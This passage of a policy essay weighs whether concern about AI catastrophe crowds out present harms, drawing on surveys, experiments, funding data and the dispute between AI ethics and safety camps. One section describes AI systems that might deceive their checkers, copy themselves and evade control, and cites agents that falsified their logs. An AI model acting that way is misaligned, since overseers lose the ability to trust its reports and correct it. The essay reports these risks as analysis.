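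American policy on screening has been unsteady. In 2024 the government announced that researchers with federal money would have to buy DNA from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the rules, but they missed the deadline. The 2024 rules also didn't cover buyers without federal funding, who would probably include any attacker. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite toxins so that some screening software failed to recognise them, and that an update caught most but not all of the rewritten versions. A dual-benefit project such as screening can therefore need specialised AI work to stay useful.

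### One register, one agency?

An all-hazards risk register rates very different dangers on one scale, so a government can see which ones it has neglected. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires something similar. It makes the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for assessing global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. It also calls for plans to keep people alive after a catastrophe, and for an exercise to test those plans.

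RAND's 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroids, supervolcanoes and AI. Assessing AI alongside the other risks requires considering how it might make nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, which a separate AI report might leave out. But listing the risks together can also give a false impression that they are comparable. Estimates for asteroids and AI, for example, may deserve very different amounts of trust even when they appear in the same column.

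Present-day and AI risks can share a register without being managed by the same agency. In May 2026 a council that Trump had appointed to review FEMA proposed replacing it with a leaner body and giving states more responsibility. CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role* (2026) reports the council's view that accumulated missions, including vaccination during the pandemic, had drawn FEMA away from its core role and created backlogs. The council was not neutral, and some disaster experts fear that states could not cope with the extra work. Still, its complaint is a fair warning against adding AI to an emergency agency's duties without adding staff.

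One alternative is to put specialists in the same institution. RAND has a Global and Emerging Risks division that covers AI, biological threats, climate change and competition between states. It has separate centres for AI security and for the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, and a forecasting team. This could let a biologist and an AI researcher share methods without doing each other's jobs. The division's supporters include Coefficient Giving and Longview, which already fund several of these fields, so it is not evidence that funders with opposite goals will cooperate.

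Whoever controls a shared institution can change its purpose. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Work on weapons and cyberattacks continued, and a new team began studying criminal misuse such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute still addressed some present harms, but not the ones many critics of AI care about most. An anti-discrimination campaigner who had supported the institute as a common project would have lost the benefit of doing so with one announcement. This is the political version of the third row in the funders' table, where one side keeps contributing after the other has stopped.

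### Could shared methods miss what is new?

Some people who work on advanced AI would object that coalitions favour dual-benefit work for the wrong reason, namely that it addresses problems everybody already understands, such as cyberattacks on hospitals. Advanced AI is different, in their view, because it might deceive the people checking it, copy itself and act against its overseers before they realise anything is wrong. Methods built for viruses and power stations were designed for hazards that don't try to defeat them.

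Suppose the risk from advanced AI is 10%. Six percentage points come from routes that resemble existing dangers, such as misuse by terrorists or accidents in infrastructure, and four come from AI systems that deliberately evade control. If shared methods halved the first part, the total would fall to 7%. If they removed it, 4% would remain, and more spending on those methods would not reduce it. A funder who thinks nine of the ten points come from evasion could expect shared methods to remove at most one point.

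The British case suggests that institutions can also be biased toward less familiar dangers, since that institute kept those and dropped a familiar one. Some shared methods do apply to a hostile AI. A lock on DNA orders works against any customer who needs physical materials, and records that an AI cannot alter help whether a log is wrong because of sabotage or an ordinary bug. Concrete failures may also teach researchers about later ones. The agents that falsified their logs at Hugging Face, for example, behaved much as a hostile AI might in the future.

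The objection still holds for research into giving AI systems the aims people intend and detecting when they only appear to have them. Some of that work may improve today's chatbots, but a coalition that needed every member to benefit equally would cut the parts that matter only for much more capable systems. It would probably also cut arms-control negotiations, because they do little for most AI problems. If two funders put their whole budgets into shared projects, nobody would be left to pay for either kind of work. If they matched each other's contributions with only part of their budgets, they could gain from cooperating and still have money for the work that only one of them wants.

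## Does concern about AI catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

Even if funders with different goals cooperate, they may compete for the public's attention and for politicians' time. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to AI catastrophe takes attention away from present AI harms. A wider version of the claim also covers attention to dangers outside AI, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

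People who say that concern about AI catastrophe crowds out other concerns may mean that the public worries less about biased algorithms after hearing about extinction. They may also mean that journalists write less about biased algorithms, legislators neglect the problem, foundations spend their money elsewhere, or researchers choose other careers. Some of these claims could be true and others false, because officials' time is fixed but public worry may not be.

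Whether concern about AI catastrophe crowds out other concerns depends largely on whether total attention to AI can grow. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in a year, 80 of them about present harms. If extinction warnings lead it to run 200 stories, 100 of them about present harms, the share about present harms falls from 80% to 50%, but the number rises from 80 to 100. If a parliamentary committee with a fixed 100 hours for AI made the same change in share, it would cut its time on present harms from 80 hours to 50.

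### The argument for distraction

The argument became prominent in spring 2023, when leading researchers and chief executives began warning publicly about extinction. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should focus on the real, present risks that experts had been describing for years. On 30 May many AI leaders signed a statement calling avoiding extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responded the next day that Covid was still spreading, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change had very likely already begun. It questioned whether extinction from AI was equally pressing.

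In June, Nature's editors gave two reasons to stop talking about an AI doomsday. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating technology companies. They also argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and excludes other communities. Neither reason depends on how much the public worries about AI, so a survey of public worry cannot refute them.

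Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and says a threat to the whole species should meet a standard at least that strict. This is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but it doesn't determine how many hours a regulator should spend on it, and Price accepts that time and money are finite. He recommends studying short-term and long-term risks together, partly to avoid inefficient specialisation.

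Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make a more developed case on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people. They take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists compare them with present harms. If a small chance of extinction is multiplied by trillions of future lives, they argue, no present violation of human rights can outweigh it. They also argue that such calculations give more weight to disasters that are easy to model. Rights violations could erode democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against an existential threat, but this longer chain of causes gets much less attention.

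The crowding-out argument is right about a funder who accepts the largest estimates of the future population, because present harms would always count for less than risks to that population. It is weaker against people who fear AI for the sake of those now alive, which is the concern behind Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case. Legislators also have many different priorities, and few legislators are likely to count lives a million years from now.

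Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient topic for AI companies, because it does not threaten their present business. Whether it threatens their business depends on the proposed remedy, since a compulsory halt to training would probably cost a leading AI company far more than an audit for bias. Companies have used the distraction argument themselves. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions.

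### Do extinction headlines reduce worry about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about individual worry in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

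One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

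Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they said how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table compares the group that read about existential risk with the control group. The adjusted p-values account for the number of tests, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

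| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (p below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not reported | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |
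| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not reported | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, though the increase of 0.28 points was only 7% of the range of the five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction even thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

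Only the second experiment provides real support for the hypothesis. Its participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that only just missed significance after adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and if none of the effects were real, three or four would pass an unadjusted 5% test by chance. The third experiment, which was larger and partly meant to check the first two, found a small rise instead. Its results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so they rule out a large fall but not a small one.

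Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means human extinction. Perhaps many people give any serious harm a high score, in which case a ten-point scale cannot show how much worse they think extinction would be.

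The design has other limits. People could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a minister with one free week has to choose which risk to spend it on. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked about petitions, but their conclusion rests mainly on the separate ratings. The control group had probably seen extinction warnings in the previous year's news, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines rather than of the whole public debate. Participants also read the headlines only once, so the results are weak evidence about how parliaments or funders respond over several years.

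Even so, this is the best direct evidence on any version of the hypothesis. It refutes the claim that a few extinction stories make people stop caring about present harms.

### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Psychologists have studied a similar question about climate change for much longer. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can worry only so much, so worry about a new threat reduces worry about an older or more distant one. The COVID-19 pandemic was a strong test of this hypothesis because it was far more frightening than a set of headlines and lasted for months.

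In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 Britons in April 2019 and June 2020. Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change on four measures, three of which did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more likely to believe that climate change was real and that humans had caused it. After three months of lockdown, 55% considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19.

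Attention to climate change fell much more than worry about it, which stayed about the same. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% before March 2020 to 0.064% afterwards, a fall of 56%. Some of that fall may have occurred because the earlier period was unusually busy, with the youth climate strikes and the Australian wildfires. Still, the fall was a loss for campaigners who needed people to talk about climate change in 2020.

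*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews several other studies that did find a fall in worry. Concern about climate change seemed to fall in Britain and the United States during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and it fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident in Japan, people who worried more about some threats worried less about others. In a large European experiment, mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression lowered support for climate policies compared with a message about climate alone. This experiment is particularly relevant to AI because it measured support for policy, and people might keep worrying about a problem while becoming less willing to pay for a solution. But in a German experiment, the war in Ukraine did not reduce willingness to support climate action, and another study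 found that climate concern rose in several European countries during the pandemic.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians by telephone in autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those the war had affected least. After adjustment for age, sex and region, the odds of high rather than low worry were 2.35 times as high in the worst-affected group. But only 40% of the middle group were highly worried, so worry did not rise steadily with the war's effects.

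The survey was done only once, after the invasion, so it can't show that war increased climate worry. People who choose the top of one scale may also choose the top of another. The question was about bad weather that respondents might experience within three years, and some may have been thinking of environmental damage from the war. But the result makes it hard to believe that a terrible immediate danger always drives out worry about other threats.

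*Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (Ogunbode, Player and colleagues, 2025), a British study of 539 young adults, also found that people who worried more about climate change worried more about the economy, politics and relationships. Some people may worry more about everything, so the correlation cannot show how a new threat affects a person's worries.

Together, these studies contradict the simple rule that each new worry replaces an old one, though older worries may still fall slightly in some circumstances. The studies give more support to a limit on attention than to a limit on worry. Journalists and politicians could therefore be spending less time on present AI harms even though Hoes and Gilardi found that worry about those harms persisted.

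### How the public ranks AI's risks

Recent polls about AI show mostly concerns about everyday life. If extinction had taken over public thinking, people should mention it first when asked about AI's dangers. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 American adults how AI would affect people's abilities. Half expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% expected an improvement. AP-NORC (2025) found that 41% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel.

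Civiqs asked Americans in *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) to explain in their own words why AI was unsafe, and their main reasons were false information, malicious use and too little control or regulation. The last two could include catastrophic risks, but people who fear scams or badly run companies might give the same answers.

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe and found that they expected AI to worsen many parts of their lives, including their relationships. The Digital Speaker's *60% Fear AI Love More Than Mass Unemployment*, a commentator's post, puts fear that AI will replace relationships at 60% and fear of mass unemployment at 57%. If those figures are right, the two fears are almost equally common, and the title exaggerates the difference. Seismic describes five groups as ready for civic action, but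 it campaigns for responsible AI and so has an interest in finding that the public is close to mobilising.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), co-written by Seismic staff, draws on the same survey and notes that most people support strong regulation of AI, but that AI as a whole still ranks low among public concerns. It also argues that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. This makes the distraction hypothesis less plausible, because a message that mobilises few people is unlikely to have drawn many away from other causes.

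However, Rethink Priorities found that Americans' worry about AI rose between 2023 and 2025. Gizmodo reports a poll in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen more than any other in a year, passing climate change, guns and abortion. In a ranking, one issue can rise only if others fall, so AI's rise doesn't show that people had become less worried about climate change. The ranking may still matter to a politician who has time for only the top few issues.

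These polls used different questions, so their results don't show exactly how people would rank extinction against unemployment or bias. Most also date from 2025, before this year's autonomous hacks by AI agents. They show that present harms were still prominent in people's minds two years after the extinction warnings, but not whether those harms would have been more prominent without the warnings.

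### Have the warnings displaced media coverage?

Swoboda and colleagues test the distraction argument by asking whether each alleged effect happened, whether discussion of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract people from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings about extinction do. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Not all of them are neutral, since one works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training.

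Much of their evidence comes from a review written in late 2023, which compared interest in present harms before and after that spring's warnings, using Google searches as one measure of attention. With general interest in AI accounted for, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, tended to rise when searches about existential risk rose. So did searches for Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype. Searches for "copyright" fell moderately and those for "AI ethics" fell slightly. The other effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

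The review also found that several critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings. But people may have looked up Bender because she was criticising the warnings, which would show interest in the dispute and not necessarily in biased software. Search data also doesn't measure what newspapers print, so the claim that media coverage of present harms fell remains mostly untested. The evidence from search and social media does, however, count against a general collapse in interest.

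Researchers could test this better by counting news stories about particular harms, such as faulty welfare algorithms, before and after a burst of coverage of extinction warnings. They would also need a comparison, perhaps with countries where the warnings received little coverage, because ChatGPT increased reporting on nearly every aspect of AI at the same time.

### Have legislators neglected present harms?

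The early record in the United States contradicts the strongest claim about legislation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came months after the extinction statement and covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of hypothetical harms shifts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". That year, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy technology. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other false content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models.

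Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 gives more support to the distraction hypothesis. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments could deal better with present harms. This division of labour is sensible if those bodies do the work, but the organisers could not guarantee that they would.

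The balance has since shifted further towards catastrophic risks in some places. American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and the British institute has decided to drop bias from its work. Concern about catastrophe may have drawn attention away from other harms in these cases, but the changes don't prove that it did. A state could regulate frontier models and also pass a separate law on hiring software, and the British government may have cared little about bias regardless of what it had heard about extinction.

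Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the best reply to Hoes and Gilardi in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They accept that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but point out that the experiments leave open how distraction affects political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The finite-pool research supports this distinction, because attention to climate change fell in 2020 while concern barely changed. Low public interest in AI could also increase the influence of insiders, since legislators have less reason to follow voters on an issue that decides few votes.

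As an example of such influence, Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about AI catastrophe gained access to an important office. Showing distraction would also require evidence that his office spent less time on present harms than it otherwise would have.

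Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. A regulator worried about bias might require companies to clean their training data, while one worried about loss of control might consider that useless. Writing and enforcing rules for either concern takes staff time. The two aims could also support each other, since a law that gives auditors access to models may help with both.

Extinction warnings did not stop governments in the United States from acting on present harms in 2023 and 2024. It is plausible that they displaced some of that work, but this is untested. Researchers could compare states that passed a frontier AI law with similar states that did not, counting the present-harm bills each passed in the following session. Records of regulators' working hours would be better evidence, because a law has little effect if nobody has time to enforce it.

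### Has AI safety taken money and talent?

Loi and colleagues contrast the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety with the neglect of more immediate concerns, such as emotional manipulation by AI systems. But that figure does not show where the money would have gone otherwise. If a donor's second choice was malaria nets, giving to AI safety may leave some children without nets, but it takes nothing from groups that fight biased algorithms.

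Groups working on present harms have usually relied on other donors. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. The foundation also increased its yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of current AI, from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say over how many years.

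These grants are good evidence that groups working on present harms did not lose money immediately, but much weaker evidence about the longer run, because foundations can take months to approve a grant and years to change their priorities. Funding could also have risen because donors had become more interested in AI as a whole, even if the extinction warnings kept it lower than it would otherwise have been. Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown enormously since then, but that growth alone does not show whether groups working on present harms lost anything.

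Competition is easier to show within a single budget. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund moved most of its money to AI, for example, applicants working on other dangers had less to share. But the evidence is mixed on whether funding for work on non-AI catastrophic risks has fallen across all funders.

The same issue applies more strongly to talent, since one researcher cannot do two full-time jobs. Effort has clearly moved towards AI in at least one case. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it was narrowing its focus to help people work on the arrival of AGI, while keeping its existing advice on other problems available. Some of its readers will now hear mainly about AI, and less about pandemics or global poverty than they once would have.

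That is evidence that advice changed, but it doesn't show how many people changed careers. A new AI safety researcher is a loss to the campaign against biased algorithms if they would otherwise have audited parole software, but not if they would otherwise have built advertising software. Training programmes could find out which fields lose people to AI safety by asking applicants what they will do if rejected, then following up a year later with everyone who applied. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off would show what the accepted ones would otherwise have done.

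## What does it cost the AI safety community to seem dismissive of other suffering?

Even if the AI safety community takes no money or attention from other causes, it may lose support by seeming not to care about them. For example, a campaigner against biased algorithms is unlikely to sign a joint letter with AI safety researchers if she believes they look down on her work. How much support the community loses depends on how many people have this impression and whether it changes what they do. There is plenty of evidence that some influential critics have this impression, but very little about how it affects anyone else.

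### How the reputation formed

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In her 2022 essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, she described effective altruism as an "overwhelmingly white male group" with "alarming levels of influence". She argued that the movement was neglecting present harms and, in the name of safety, driving AI research and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems". The essay appeared weeks after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had publicly promoted effective altruism.

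Relations between AI ethics and AI safety were already poor. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had assumed the two were more or less the same subject until he went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022 and learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), who recounts this, thinks the remark is exaggerated but truer than he would like.

The quarrel reached the newspapers in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its letter cited the paper that had led to Gebru's departure from Google. DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, replied that the letter's hypothetical risks were the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the actual harms". Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*,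 "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

That May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google and began warning that AI might take over. When CNN asked him about Gebru's criticisms, he said that she and her colleagues had "rather different concerns" from his, which "aren't as existentially serious", according to West Hawaii Today (2023). He added that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving the company, which was an unfortunate remark because Gebru had spoken up while still there and lost her job. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told Fast Company Middle East that women, particularly women of colour, had generally raised the earliest and most concrete concerns about AI, and that it was "notable who seems easy to ignore".

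A related complaint is that speculation about the future displaces the concerns of poorer countries. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 essay in Transformer, quotes a Brookings Institution article arguing that AI safety discussion mainly serves technological institutions and people in high-income countries. The essay gives the example of content moderators in Nairobi, who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and now runs a programme for people making videos about AI safety, asked how a movement without people like him could know how they feel.

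### What the advocates said

The advocates' own words were usually milder than their critics' accounts of them. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* answers "Absolutely not" when asked whether the institute was unconcerned about present harms. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the "negative impacts of AI that are already being felt". Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, argued in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that it would be reckless either to prioritize only present harms or to ignore them.

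DAIR's claim that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was too strong. DAIR listed the spread of synthetic media among those harms, yet it welcomed the letter's proposal for watermarks that would help people recognise such media.

The critics still had reasons for their impression. The extinction statement is a single sentence that mentions pandemics and nuclear war but no present AI harm, and most people who saw it probably never read the press release. Hinton was comparing two dangers, and he may have meant only that biased software does not threaten the survival of the species. But someone arrested because of faulty face recognition could reasonably take him to mean that her arrest was not serious. Mitchell also had a complaint that better wording would not have answered. She told Fortune (2023) she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a powerful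 position at Google, especially after Gebru's departure.

People who disagree about AI may share more values than they realise. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. For example, Yann LeCun thinks the dangers are manageable and Roman Yampolskiy does not, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They differ over how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

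Podcast guests left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual claims. A listener who has to guess what a speaker cares about may guess wrongly. But these figures don't cover the ethics and safety camps, whose dispute over whose suffering comes first may really be about values.

### Has AI safety lost allies among ethics researchers?

Ethics researchers seem to be the allies AI safety is most likely to have lost. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that they should be natural allies and that Gebru and Mitchell deserve as much support as possible. The writer then quotes a tweet in which Gebru referred to "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit". This is an anecdote about one critic, though a prominent one.

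In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified them by keyword and mapped who had co-written papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The fields have similar numbers of specialists, so if specialists had paired up at random, the figure would have been about 50%.

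Some of the other results look less dramatic beside what chance would produce. Roytburg and Miller repeated their analysis after randomly shuffling the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors:

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the fields that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
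| Safety–ethics pairs of authors linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

A few well-connected authors link the two fields, but they would link them nearly as much if the field labels were meaningless. The table's last row is better evidence of a gap. Even so, 51% of the authors in the network had keywords from both fields in their papers, so many researchers don't fit neatly into one field.

The study also can't show that the quarrel caused the gap. Researchers usually publish with colleagues who share their training, so a chemist may rarely write with a physicist even if they get along. If the events of 2023 drove people apart, collaboration between safety and ethics should have fallen afterwards, compared with collaboration between other neighbouring fields. Roytburg and Miller's main figures combine all the years, so they don't show whether this happened.

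### What the public thinks

Most Americans have no opinion of effective altruism because they have never heard of it. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults in early 2025, 12% said they knew the term, but only 1–2% could explain it even loosely. Such claims are unreliable, since 8% also said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up.

Among people who really knew about effective altruism, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement about 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The scandal may have damaged the movement's reputation, though people who follow financial scandals could be more critical anyway. The comparison also rests on only 1–2% of the sample, or about 55 to 110 people.

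Rethink Priorities then described effective altruism to people who didn't know about it, and 57% reacted positively and 7% negatively. Democrats liked it more than Republicans did, by 67% to 50%. But the description mentioned global poverty and factory farming as well as AI, so the results don't show how people would react to a movement that seems to care only about AI. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse 2024* found that Americans rated traditional causes, such as cancer research and mental health, as more important. An organisation that belittled those causes could therefore lose public support.

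A direct test would randomly assign people to hear the same AI safety proposal from a speaker who dismisses poverty, one who acknowledges it, or one who doesn't mention it. Researchers could then ask whether people trusted the speaker and supported the proposal. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on extinction headlines measured what people worried about, not what they thought of the person warning them.

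Evidence that the reputation has lost votes in legislatures is anecdotal too. Transformer repeats a former Biden official's remark to Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". But *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes how the three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures. The team did this by talking about catastrophic risk, so seeming preoccupied with catastrophe does not always put politicians off, though nobody has counted those who refused to listen.

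### Recruits and trust

The movement's membership is visibly narrow, but the cause is less clear. Transformer estimates that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. In a survey two years earlier, 17 prominent AI safety experts most often criticised their own community for overly theoretical arguments and insularity. One reader of the Transformer essay wrote that newcomers who do not share the most pessimistic views are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". Another described outsiders who take the courses, volunteer and finally get hired, but still find the culture closed to them. These comments are anecdotes, and neither reader blamed indifference to other suffering.

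The Rethink Priorities survey suggests another explanation, that the movement may have failed to reach some groups rather than offended them. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know about effective altruism, but women, Black respondents and Hispanic respondents all liked the description of it more than average. However, the description they judged again included poverty.

Distrust of motives may be the most serious problem, because people who distrust a speaker may also reject good evidence. Mitchell told Reuters that the pause letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. In the survey of experts, Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders find it hard to trust stated motives that tend to lead to the same actions as seeking power. Daniel Filan of METR compared the situation to people very worried about climate change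 founding the three biggest oil companies, which might make an observer think something was going wrong. Speaking more kindly about poverty would not remove this distrust, because it comes from the movement's links with AI companies.

### The case for a broad coalition

Transformer's essay argues that AI safety advocates should join forces with people who are worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, calls these worries "symptoms" of an attempt by a few unaccountable investors and executives to gain enormous power. He thinks people who fear extinction are opposing the same thing. He expects Congress to pass AI laws regardless, and the groups that organise will shape them. The industry has far more money, so AI safety advocates need allies with votes.

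John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, says openly that he cares mainly about extinction. He thinks advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination" by starting with the worries people already have. A father might first oppose the data centre behind his child's school and only later ask what the company is building there.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds a psychological reason. Stories that move people to act usually have somebody to rescue, but extinction leaves no survivor to root for. The essay contrasts small AI safety protests with town meetings about data centres, some of which drew so many people that they moved outdoors. It also cites a Seismic Foundation finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more warnings about extinction. However, other surveys found that worry about AI as a whole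 rose over a similar period, and the timing doesn't show that the warnings caused the fall. The crowds at town meetings show only that people care about a building near their homes, and those people may have no interest in limits on training AI.

AI safety researchers' biggest worry about a broad coalition is that it would drop extinction from its demands. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that mass movements need simple demands that stay the same for years, while good AI policy keeps changing. A movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, for example, would now have an unworkable demand. Members would also find it hard to agree that a change of plan was working, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, can switch from seat belts to speed limits because everybody can count the deaths. Leicht expects more popular causes,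 such as hostility to technology companies, to take over the movement.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also notes how little the possible allies have in common. They include striking Hollywood writers, towns fighting data centres and researchers who write about the singularity. One reader of Transformer's later essay objected to its advice to put the worst-affected people at the centre, since extinction would affect everyone as badly as possible. McCoy could reply that extinction may disappear from the agenda anyway if the people trying to prevent it stay outside the coalition.

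A popular campaign can also attract anger that its organisers can't control. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had reportedly written about existential risk from AI. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with Sherman, just over two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. Transformer's essay argues that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet. Leicht fears that opponents will blame every AI safety group for a movement's worst moments. He cites research showing that radical activists can help moderates, but only if the public can tell the two apart, which would be difficult if the same donors paid for both.

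### The case for a narrow focus

Leicht's alternative leaves room for present harms. He favours small organisations that speak for a real constituency on a particular issue, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. He opposes AI safety funders building a mass movement, because politicians could then dismiss even genuine public concern as manufactured. When a reader argued that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who hears about the greatest risks to their families, Leicht replied that democratic engagement was important and that he objected only to incubating it strategically.

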